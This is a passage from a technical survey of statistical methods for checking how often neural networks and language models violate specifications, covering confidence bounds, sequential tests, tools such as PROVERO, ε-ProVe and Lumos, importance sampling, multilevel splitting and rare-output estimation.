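If $k=0$, the lower end is 0, and if $k=n$, the upper end is 1. The true violation fraction in the running example is 0.5%. If 1,000 draws produce five violations, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0% to 4.8%.

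*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson and warns that many tools use intervals that miss the true probability more often than stated. The worst is the textbook interval $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p=k/n$. If the sample contains no violation, this interval is the single point zero, however few the draws. On the running example, 100 draws contain no violation 61% of the time, so this "95%" interval is wrong in at least 61% of cases.

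### When no violation turns up

For a network that rarely fails, the usual result is zero violations. If the violation probability is $p$, $n$ draws are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx2.996$. Showing that the violation probability is at most 0.5% takes 598 draws with no violations at 95% confidence, or 919 at the 99% confidence used in the first section. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits δ equally between its two ends, so at 95% confidence its upper end after zero violations is about 3.7/n. Showing that the probability is at most one in a million takes about three million draws with no violations at 95% confidence, and for much smaller probabilities engineers use methods such as multilevel splitting.

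A network can satisfy the specification and still fail this test. The running example violates its property on at most 0.5% of inputs, but 598 samples contain about three violations on average and contain none only 5% of the time. Even a network with a violation probability of 0.1% passes only 55% of the time.

Tolerating a few violations makes a good network more likely to pass. If 1,830 draws produce at most four violations, we can also claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.5%. The network with a true violation probability of 0.1% passes this test 96% of the time.

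### Sequential tests and statistical model checking

Setting the sample size in advance can waste samples on a network that fails very often. Sequential tests avoid this by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough.

Sampling methods entered verification through statistical model checking, introduced in separate papers by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues. Ordinary model checking explores every state that a system such as a communication protocol can reach, and there are often too many. Statistical model checking simulates the system many times and tests whether the share of runs that satisfy the specification is above a threshold. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, point out that this only requires being able to run the system, and that its running time does not depend on the number of states.

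They also note that sampling cannot handle choices that follow no probability distribution. An attacker's choice of input follows no such distribution, so sampling cannot establish adversarial robustness.

No test can reliably separate a network just below a threshold from one just above it. The engineer therefore names two values, say $p_0=0.1\%$ for a clearly good network and $p_1=0.5\%$ for a clearly bad one, and accepts either verdict in between. This gap is called the indifference region. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test then tracks how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$ does:

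$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Let α be the tolerated probability of failing a good network and β that of passing a bad one. The network fails once Λ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and passes once Λ drops to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. (Legay and Delahaye mistakenly swap the two verdicts.) These thresholds are slightly approximate, but Wald proved that the actual error probabilities sum to at most α + β.

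With α = β = 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each violation multiplies Λ by 5, and each clean draw multiplies it by about 0.996. A network with no violations passes after 734 draws, and each violation postpones the pass by about 400 draws. A network fails if it has two violations within the first 70 draws. On average, the test takes roughly 1,150 draws for a network with a violation probability of 0.1% and 800 for one with 0.5%, compared with 1,830 for the fixed plan.

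### PROVERO

PROVERO applies this approach to neural networks. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to decide whether the violation probability is below a threshold θ, with a margin η and an error probability δ:

$$P[\text{Yes}\mid p\le\theta]\ge1-\delta,\qquad P[\text{No}\mid p>\theta+\eta]\ge1-\delta.$$

Either answer is acceptable when $p$ is between θ and θ + η, so a "Yes" supports only the claim that $p$ is at most θ + η. In one main experiment, θ is 0.01% and η is 0.1%, so "Yes" means that $p$ is at most 0.11%, eleven times the stated threshold.

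PROVERO first runs the tests that need few samples. If the threshold is 10% and the true value is 30%, a small sample is enough to show that $p$ is well above the threshold. The algorithm starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold and halves them until a test is conclusive. If none is, it draws many more samples for a final test on the narrow gap between θ and θ + η. Each test could be wrong, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it might run, which keeps the total chance of error below δ.

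Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 networks. Thirty-three were MNIST classifiers with about 3,000 to 90,000 hidden neurons, and five were ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million. Each test concerned the share of misclassified images in a perturbation ball. PROVERO took about 30 seconds per image on the MNIST networks. On the ImageNet networks it took about half an hour, drawing roughly 650,000 samples at 0.003 seconds each. It left fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases undecided.

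ERAN, a worst-case verifier, timed out on all five large networks. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the radius exceeded 0.05. However, when ERAN confirms a property, it proves that the ball contains no violations, which PROVERO cannot do.

PROVERO also works on randomized networks, because each run on a random input still either violates the property or doesn't, with a fixed probability, even when the network adds its own randomness. On a network that adds noise internally, it took 20,753 draws and about 25 minutes per image. It found a violation fraction below 1%, within its margin, at five times the radius covered by the network's worst-case certificate.

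The reported savings are less convincing. Baluta and colleagues state that PROVERO needs 27 to 687 times fewer draws than direct estimation, but their baseline formula, $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$, gives six times as many draws as Hoeffding's inequality requires for the same decision. The 687-fold saving corresponds to an average of 80,424 draws, with θ = 0.01%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%. A fixed plan of 10,550 draws, where the answer is "Yes" if there are at most four violations, gives the same guarantee and can stop at the fifth violation, since the answer is then settled. PROVERO does poorly here because θ is smaller than η, so it cannot test below the threshold early and can only answer "Yes" at the final test.

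### Finding safe regions with ε-ProVe

These tests estimate how often a network fails but not where. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use the same statistics to map the safe part of the input space. Their tool, ε-ProVe, relies on tolerance limits, which the statistician Samuel Wilks studied in 1942. Draw $n$ inputs from a region and record the smallest output. With confidence

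$$\alpha=1-R^n,$$

at least a fraction $R$ of the region has outputs no smaller than that. (Here α is the confidence, not an error probability.) If an output of zero or more is safe and the smallest recorded output is safe, then at least a fraction $R$ of the region is safe. This is the zero-violation bound again, and $R=0.995$ with α = 0.95 gives 598 draws.

ε-ProVe applies the test to boxes. If all $n$ outputs are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all violate the property, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half with new draws, until the boxes reach a minimum size. The experiments use 3,500 draws per box, so that every box labelled safe should be at least 99.5% safe, with 99.9% confidence for all of them together.

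| Network | Boxes labelled safe | Their total volume | Time | Safe fraction by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 2 inputs | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1%, exact count in 234 min |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59%, a million draws in 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25%, a million draws in 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_3, φ2 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100%, a million draws in 0.5 s |

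Up to 0.5% of the volume labelled safe may still violate the property, so the guaranteed safe fraction for network 2_1 is about 97.0%.

The last column shows how well plain sampling works when only the violation fraction is needed. For network 2_1, a million samples gave a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73% to 0.77% in 0.6 seconds. This interval is more than a hundred times narrower than CountingProVe's. ε-ProVe is slower because it also finds where the safe inputs are, and because it does this by splitting boxes, it again depends on the input dimension.

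The proof of the 99.9% confidence has a gap. Marzari and colleagues count only the boxes that the tool returns with a label, but every box it tests could look safe by luck, including those it later splits, so the calculation should count them all. With 3,500 draws per box, keeping the total error probability within 0.1% allows about 41,600 tests, so the guarantee holds if the tool runs fewer than that.

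A later tool, RF-ProVe, replaces the fixed halving with a method based on random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that RF-ProVe describes the safe region more compactly, with statistical guarantees on what fraction of each region it returns is safe and how much of the whole safe region these regions cover together.

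### Certifying a safety margin

A count of violations treats an output just inside the safe set like one far inside it. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, certify a margin instead. They give each output $y$ a safety level $s(y)$, which is zero or more exactly when the output is safe, and look for the highest level that the network reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

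$$\bar r(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,r : P[s(f(X))\ge r]\ge1-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

A chance constraint is a requirement that must hold only with a given probability. In the running example, the safety level is the output. At ε = 1%, the answer is 0.041, because 99% of the inputs in the square produce an output of at least 0.041.

Chance constraints are hard to compute with exactly. The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, replaces the constraint with $N$ random draws and requires all of them to comply. Here the solution is simply the smallest safety level among the draws. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it does not exceed $\bar r(\varepsilon)$ if

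$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+1\right).$$

For ε = 0.5% and δ = 5%, this gives 1,599 draws. The 598 draws from the zero-violation bound are enough, because the smallest of $N$ values is too high only if every draw lands above the level sought. The general formula is useful when the certificate must also describe the outputs, for instance by a ball that contains them with probability 1 − ε. In that case, $p$ replaces the 1 in the formula, where $p$ is the number of parameters that describe the ball's centre and radius.

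The smallest ball around the outputs is often a bad choice. In one example, a network is safe on every permitted input, but this ball overlaps the unsafe set. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore also reward distance from the unsafe set when choosing the ball, and the ball chosen this way certifies the network.

They compared their method with PROVEN, using ten MNIST images per network and independent uniform noise on each pixel. On a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the worst-case certificate reached an average radius of 0.024. For ε = 0.1%, PROVEN's average margin was positive at that radius but negative at 0.05. The margin estimated by sampling was still positive at 0.5, using 25,026 draws that took about two seconds. Sampling runs the network itself, so it avoids the looseness of PROVEN's linear bounds.

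The margins themselves are inconsistent, however. At radius 0.01, PROVEN guarantees an average margin of 68.9 with probability 99.9%, yet the smallest sampled margin is about 37, whether the sampling method draws 101 inputs or 25,026. The two figures cannot describe the same images and rival classes, so the two methods probably used different random choices of them. The results are also averages over ten images, each with a single rival class, so a positive average does not certify every image.

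### Certifying language models

Bound propagation doesn't scale to large language models, and it requires the weights, which outsiders often can't access. Random sampling avoids both problems, but it requires an input distribution, and a prompt has no obvious perturbation ball to sample from. Researchers therefore define the distribution by writing programs that generate random prompts.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created *Lumos*, a programming language for this purpose. They describe earlier certifiers for biased responses, reading comprehension, dangerous conversations and tool choice, each with its own code. In Lumos, the user stores the building blocks of prompts as a graph. The program samples part of the graph, turns it into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, and passes the response to an automatic judge, which returns 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 otherwise.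 After $n$ repetitions, Lumos computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

The certifier for dangerous conversations uses a graph in which each node is a question that invites a harmful answer and edges connect questions with related meanings. A random path through three nodes becomes a three-turn conversation, which counts as safe only if the judge labels all three responses safe. The interval bounds the probability that a conversation from a random path is safe.

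Chaudhary and colleagues wrote new specifications for models that answer questions about driving scenes. In one, a program randomly places either a barrier or nothing ahead of the car and has a simulator draw the scene in heavy rain. The model then has to say whether the car needs to stop. The simulator provides the correct answer, so the judge only has to compare the model's answer with it. In another specification, the road is always clear for a right turn, and the model has to say that the turn is possible. The table shows 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each based on a reported 200 samples.

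| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |
| Must the car stop? | Llava | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
| Must the car stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |

Rain clearly changes Qwen2-VL's answers about turning, since the two intervals are far apart. In this specification, a wrong answer rules out a turn that is possible, although Chaudhary and colleagues call the wrong answers unsafe. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The question about stopping is more informative because its correct answer varies, and Qwen2-VL did better on it in the rain.

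The interval covers the probability that the judge accepts a response, which differs from the probability that the response is acceptable if the judge makes mistakes. Let $p$ now be the true acceptance probability, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts an acceptable response, and $b$ the chance that it accepts an unacceptable one. The interval then estimates

$$q=a\,p+b\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 99% of responses are acceptable and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Then $q$ is 94.1%, and 1,000 samples give an interval of about 92.5% to 95.5%, which excludes the true value of 99%. More samples only narrow the interval around 94.1%. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, but they treat better judges as a separate research problem.

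A simple fix is to widen the interval at each end by the judge's error rate, because $p$ and $q$ differ by at most the share of responses that the judge gets wrong. With an error rate of 5%, Qwen2-VL's interval for right turns in the rain would become 0% to 15%, which is still a clear failure. But nobody could use such a judge to certify that 99% of responses are acceptable. The error rate must also be estimated. If people check 598 random responses and never disagree with the judge, its error rate is at most 0.5% with 95% confidence.

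A certificate also holds only for the text-generation settings used in the test. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, Lumos used Beaver, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds for a single prompt over all the responses a model could generate. Averaged over ten specifications, the resulting interval for the probability that Qwen-3 (4B) keeps the address private was 52% to 76%. With one response per prompt under the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the default settings, which favour some responses over others.

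### What breaks the guarantee

All of these guarantees assume independent draws from one distribution, but consecutive video frames are not independent. If 598 clean frames come from six drives, and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, they amount to roughly six draws, which raises the 95% bound from 0.5% to 39%. Anderson and Sojoudi add that the assumption rules out picking the most informative samples, and that the noise distribution must not change during the test. For language models, Chaudhary and colleagues require that the judge and other tools keep no memory between runs and do not change, so cached responses or an update to the judge halfway through would invalidate the certificate. Drawing more samples also cannot show whether the distribution matches real use.

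Stopping when the result looks good also raises the chance of error. Suppose an engineer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.5%. 598 draws are enough if there are no violations, 947 if there is at most one, and 1,258 if there are at most two. Each of these plans is valid if chosen in advance. But if the engineer starts with 598 draws and extends the test to the next size whenever there are too many violations, a network with a violation probability just above 0.5% has a 9.4% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions raise that chance more. Budde and colleagues make the same point about computing a Clopper–Pearson interval after every draw and stopping once it is narrow enough. A valid test either fixes the number of draws beforehand or, like PROVERO, divides δ among its checks.

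Testing many properties has a similar effect. If 100 networks are all just above the limit and each faces a test with 95% confidence, about five will pass. Dividing δ by 100 brings the chance of even one false pass back to 5%. The divisor has to count every test that was run, including unreported ones. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so each network needs 1,517 clean draws instead of 598.

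The most damaging mistake is to retrain a network on the inputs it failed and then repeat the test on the same draws, because the network is no longer independent of them. In the extreme case, it could memorize all 598 inputs and fail on every other input, and the calculation would still give 0.5%. Drawing new inputs after every change solves this, as long as the repeated tests split a single δ among them. New draws are easy to get when a program generates the inputs, but hand-labelled test sets eventually run out.

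## Estimating very small violation probabilities

To show with 95% confidence that a violation probability is below one in a billion, the 3/n rule requires about three billion random inputs without a violation. An ACAS Xu network processes a million inputs in about 0.6 seconds, so the test would take about half an hour. The ImageNet classifiers in the PROVERO experiments take 0.003 seconds per input, so the same test would take more than 100 days.

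Measuring such a small probability takes even longer. Let $P$ be the violation probability. The share of violations among $N$ random inputs has a standard error, relative to $P$, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P\,N}},$$

so $N$ must grow roughly in proportion to $1/P$, as Bai, Huang and colleagues point out in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020). For $P=10^{-9}$ and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is 100 billion, which comes to more than nine years for an ImageNet classifier.

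### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different density $q(x)$, under which violations are more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each violation it finds:

$$P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbb{1}[\psi(f(x))\text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The weight $p(x)/q(x)$ is called the likelihood ratio. The formula is correct for every $q$ that can produce all the violations that $p$ can, but the variance depends heavily on $q$.

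In the running example with the constant 1.999, the violating triangle in the corner of the unit square has short sides of length 0.001, so plain sampling finds one violation in two million draws on average. If we instead draw both inputs uniformly between 0.999 and 1, half of the draws violate the property. This small square has a millionth of the area, so every weight is one in a million, and the estimate is ½ × 10⁻⁶, which is correct. With 1,000 draws the relative error is about 3%, and plain sampling would need two billion draws to match it.

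That was easy because we knew where the violations were. Suppose instead that the input is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network fails above 4 and below −4. Each tail has a probability of 0.0032%. An engineer who knows only about the upper tail might sample from a Gaussian centred at 4. The estimate then settles at 0.0032%, half the true value. Any draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion, but the chance of such a draw is about $6\times10^{-16}$. The true variance is therefore enormous, but the variance measured in practically any sample will be small, so the engineer can't use it to detect the error.

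High dimension makes this worse because each independent input multiplies the weight by its own factor. Suppose the noise on 784 pixels is Gaussian, and $q$ uses a standard deviation that is 10% too large. The average squared weight is only 1.0154 for one pixel, but $1.0154^{784}$ is about 160,000, and the number of draws needed grows accordingly. Even pixels that don't affect the network's answer contribute a factor. Webb and colleagues chose a different method for this reason.

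Bai and colleagues avoid both problems when the input is Gaussian and the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. They use mixed-integer programming, an exact optimization method, to find the most probable violating input, which they call a dominating point. They then exclude the half-space beyond that point and search again, until no violating input is left. The new density $q$ is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each dominating point, so it covers every violating region. They prove that, unlike with plain sampling, the number of draws needed for a given relative error does not grow exponentially as the failure threshold rises.

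The search for dominating points is the bottleneck. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies it to a digit classifier with two layers of just 20 neurons and reports a huge number of dominating points.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the violations in stages. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published it in 1951 for a problem in particle physics. The method requires a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input is to violating the property and is zero or more for a violation. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right one. In the running example, it is $-y$.

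The method sets increasing levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$, with $L_0=-\infty$, and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big[s(x)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes. As Webb and colleagues use it, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
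2. Set the level to the score that the best tenth of the samples reach, or to 0 if that score is already positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of samples at or above the level.
4. Discard the samples below the level and replace them with random copies of the survivors.
5. Move every sample by $M$ Markov chain steps. Each step proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the new input is permitted and its score is still at or above the level. (If the input distribution isn't uniform, the decision also depends on how probable the new input is compared with the old one.)
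6. Return to step 2 unless the level has reached 0.

The moves turn the copies into different inputs that still represent the input distribution restricted to scores above the current level.

The running example with the constant 1.999 shows the arithmetic. The score rises with $x_1+x_2$, so the table gives each level as a value of this sum. The numbers are for an ideal run without random error.

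| Round | Level for $x_1+x_2$ | Share of samples above it | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5528 | 10% | $10^{-1}$ |
| 2 | 1.8586 | 10% | $10^{-2}$ |
| 3 | 1.9553 | 10% | $10^{-3}$ |
| 4 | 1.9859 | 10% | $10^{-4}$ |
| 5 | 1.9955 | 10% | $10^{-5}$ |
| 6 | 1.9986 | 10% | $10^{-6}$ |
| 7 | 1.9990 (violation) | 50% | $5\times10^{-7}$ |

With 10,000 samples per round, the relative error would be about 7% if the samples were independent. The moves account for most of the network runs. At 1,000 steps per sample, the six rounds take 60 million runs, compared with about 360 million for equally accurate plain sampling. This sixfold reduction is modest, but it grows quickly as violations get rarer. For a probability a million times smaller, splitting would take about 120 million runs and plain sampling about 180 trillion.

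The estimate is correct on average if the samples at each level are perfect draws and the score has a continuous distribution. In practice, samples stay partly correlated with the inputs they were copied from, which can bias the estimate. Webb and colleagues found that more steps always helped, and that keeping the best tenth of the samples introduced less bias than keeping a quarter or a half.

### Why an estimate of zero is not a proof

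If a network has no violations, the level never reaches 0 and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and return zero once the running estimate, which can only fall, drops below a cut-off $P_{\min}$.

This zero means that the estimate fell below $P_{\min}$. The true probability may be positive but smaller than $P_{\min}$. It may also be larger, if the samples moved toward higher scores in an area where the score stays just below 0 and left a small violating region elsewhere unsampled. Violations can also exist but have probability zero under the input distribution. The method gives no confidence level for its zero, so the result isn't a statistical bound like the one from 598 draws without a violation.

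The cut-off can be extremely low. In one experiment it was $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$. In high dimension, however, a violating region can be wide in every direction and still fall below this cut-off. For example, a box 70% as wide as the perturbation ball in each of 784 pixels takes up less than $e^{-250}$ of the ball's volume.

A positive estimate does prove that the worst-case property fails, because the algorithm reaches level 0 only by finding violating inputs.

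### What splitting found in trained networks

Webb and colleagues tested the method against known answers on a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network violates 172 of its 500 test properties and satisfies the other 328. Splitting found violations for all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for all 328, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172. Since that many draws produced no violation, each of these 8 violation probabilities is probably below $3\times10^{-10}$. Where plain sampling found enough violations, the two estimates agreed closely.

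Webb and colleagues also report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude for properties that the network often violates. That comparison is biased towards splitting, because measuring a common violation does not require $10^{10}$ draws.

On image classifiers, the estimates again matched plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, 250 steps per move gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST digits, and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more steps. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, compared with about 20 minutes for five billion plain samples. A network with about two million parameters took 5 to 15 minutes, using only 300 samples because memory was limited. For the rarest violations, there was no independent value to compare with, so the evidence for those estimates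 is that they stopped changing as the number of steps grew.

Webb and colleagues estimated how often a digit classifier violated its specification at different stages of robustness training. The network first went through 100 ordinary passes over the training data, then 100 more using Wong and Kolter's method, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss in a perturbation ball. The ball's radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of these later passes. The violation probability was estimated around 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before the second stage began. At 0.2, the second stage made violations rarer. At 0.3, violations started to become more common again after about 20 passes of the second stage, a change that a worst-case verdict could have missed. Training against small perturbations thus eventually made the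 network worse at handling large ones.

The experiment also compared the share of images with a zero estimate to the share that Wong and Kolter's method certifies as robust. The first is an upper bound on the share of robust images, because every positive estimate comes with a counterexample, and the second is a lower bound. Unlike splitting, certification ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 until the 32nd pass.

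### Adding a guarantee, and using gradients

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a test with a stated probability of error. Its algorithm, Last Particle, removes only the lowest-scoring sample at each step and replaces it with a moved copy of another. In the ideal case, the number of removals before all $N$ samples violate the property follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/P)$. The test uses this distribution to set a number of removals, and the network passes if at least one sample still satisfies the property after that many.

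Suppose the limit on the violation probability is $10^{-10}$, the tolerated chance of passing a network above that limit is 1%, and the test uses $N=2$ samples. For a network exactly at the limit, it takes 46 removals on average until no safe sample remains. The test passes a network if some sample is still safe after 64 removals. With about 50 moves per replacement, this takes 3,200 network runs. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a violation to support the same claim.

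Tit and colleagues say that their method, Last Particle, takes four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues' method, but they compare single rounds, and Last Particle needs more rounds. For a limit of $10^{-10}$ and the typical settings they quote, the total saving is closer to 3,000-fold.

With just two samples, the test also often fails networks that meet the requirement. By the Poisson formula, a network with a violation probability of $10^{-12}$, a hundred times below the limit, passes only about one time in seven. With 20 samples and 512 removals, it passes 96% of the time. The probability estimate from two samples is nearly useless, because a typical run on a network with $P=10^{-10}$ gives an estimate of about $10^{-14}$.

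The 1% error probability is exact only if every replacement is an independent draw from the inputs above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the real algorithm approaches this ideal exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, but their result does not establish whether 50 moves are enough for a particular network.

Both splitting methods use only the network's outputs. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes a more efficient estimator that also uses gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each input. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes them quickly. Webb and colleagues had earlier suggested replacing their random steps with gradient-based ones so that the samples spread out faster. The theory behind splitting still holds with such steps if each one goes through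 a suitable accept-or-reject rule. The guarantee still depends on making enough moves, and the user now needs access to the network's weights.

Gradients can also guide importance sampling. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks, which search for a misleading input near a given one, to find vulnerable regions and then samples there. Tit and Furon report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method relies on the quality of the attack and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. If an attack finds one violating region but misses another, the estimate can be too low with no visible sign, as in the example with two tails.

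### Rare outputs of language models

The same problem arises for language models, which take text as input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to care about outputs too rare to appear in tests. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and a change in the inputs, perhaps caused by an attacker, can make rare outputs common.

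The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The rare event is that a chosen target token gets the highest logit. The inputs come from eight distributions, such as random Spanish tokens or random fragments of Python code that end in a colon. In each distribution, the tokens are drawn independently.

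To obtain reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that budget, plain sampling would produce an average of 0.66 occurrences of a target with probability $10^{-5}$ and fewer than 0.0001 occurrences of one with probability $10^{-9}$.

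Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one still draws each token independently, but changes the probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$ to

$$q_i(x_i)\;\propto\;p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token raises the target's logit, and the constant $T$ controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. This fails when tokens matter only in combination, for instance if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match. The other method replaces $s_i$ with the target's actual logit for the whole input and samples by a Markov chain that changes one token at a time. Its proposals are based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

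The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not require finding an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's activation vectors just before the logits for $n$ random inputs and splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which yields $n^2$ artificial activations (about 4.3 billion for $n = 65{,}536$), and counts how many would produce the target.

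The recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target requires both parts to be unusually large, and each part is that large for one input in 10,000. The method then estimates a probability of about $10^{-8}$, even if the two parts are never large together. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

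Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the Gaussian baseline. The baseline barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. The method with independent tokens did better on the smaller models, and the method using a Markov chain did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied considerably between distributions.

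Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling cannot work when violating inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the function's output as random still gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas training it to lower an extrapolated estimate might prevent failures that no search has found.

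### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Ranking these methods requires a rule for scoring errors across several orders of magnitude. For a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula, $a\hat P^{\,c}+b$, before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the fit requires the true probabilities of other target tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

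They propose a loss that stays finite without any adjustment:

$$P^{\alpha-2}\int_{P}^{\hat P}\frac{t-P}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α determines whether the loss penalizes underestimates or overestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, it penalizes the two kinds of error about equally. The table compares the two, using $\varepsilon=3.5\times10^{-12}$ as in Parulekar and Liu's main symmetric comparison.

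| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | about 3 |
| Zero, when $P=10^{-9}$ | infinite | about 30 |
| Zero, when $P=10^{-5}$ | infinite | about 3,400 |

The last two rows show that a single zero for a fairly common target can outweigh a thousand tenfold errors, and the size of that penalty depends on ε. Parulekar and Liu report that their rankings stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, but the average score of a method that often returns zero hardly reflects the accuracy of its other estimates.

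The same work introduces GA-AMLS, which applies adaptive multilevel splitting to a language model's final activations because, unlike text, they can change in arbitrarily small steps. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from random inputs and scores each sample by the target token's lead over the best other token. It then raises the level as in ordinary splitting and moves the samples with steps that follow the gradient of the fitted distribution.

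With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat GA-AMLS under the Itakura–Saito loss and the new loss with α = 2, because these losses penalize underestimates more than overestimates and Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. That bias might suit an auditor worried about missing a catastrophic failure better than someone who has to investigate every alarm.

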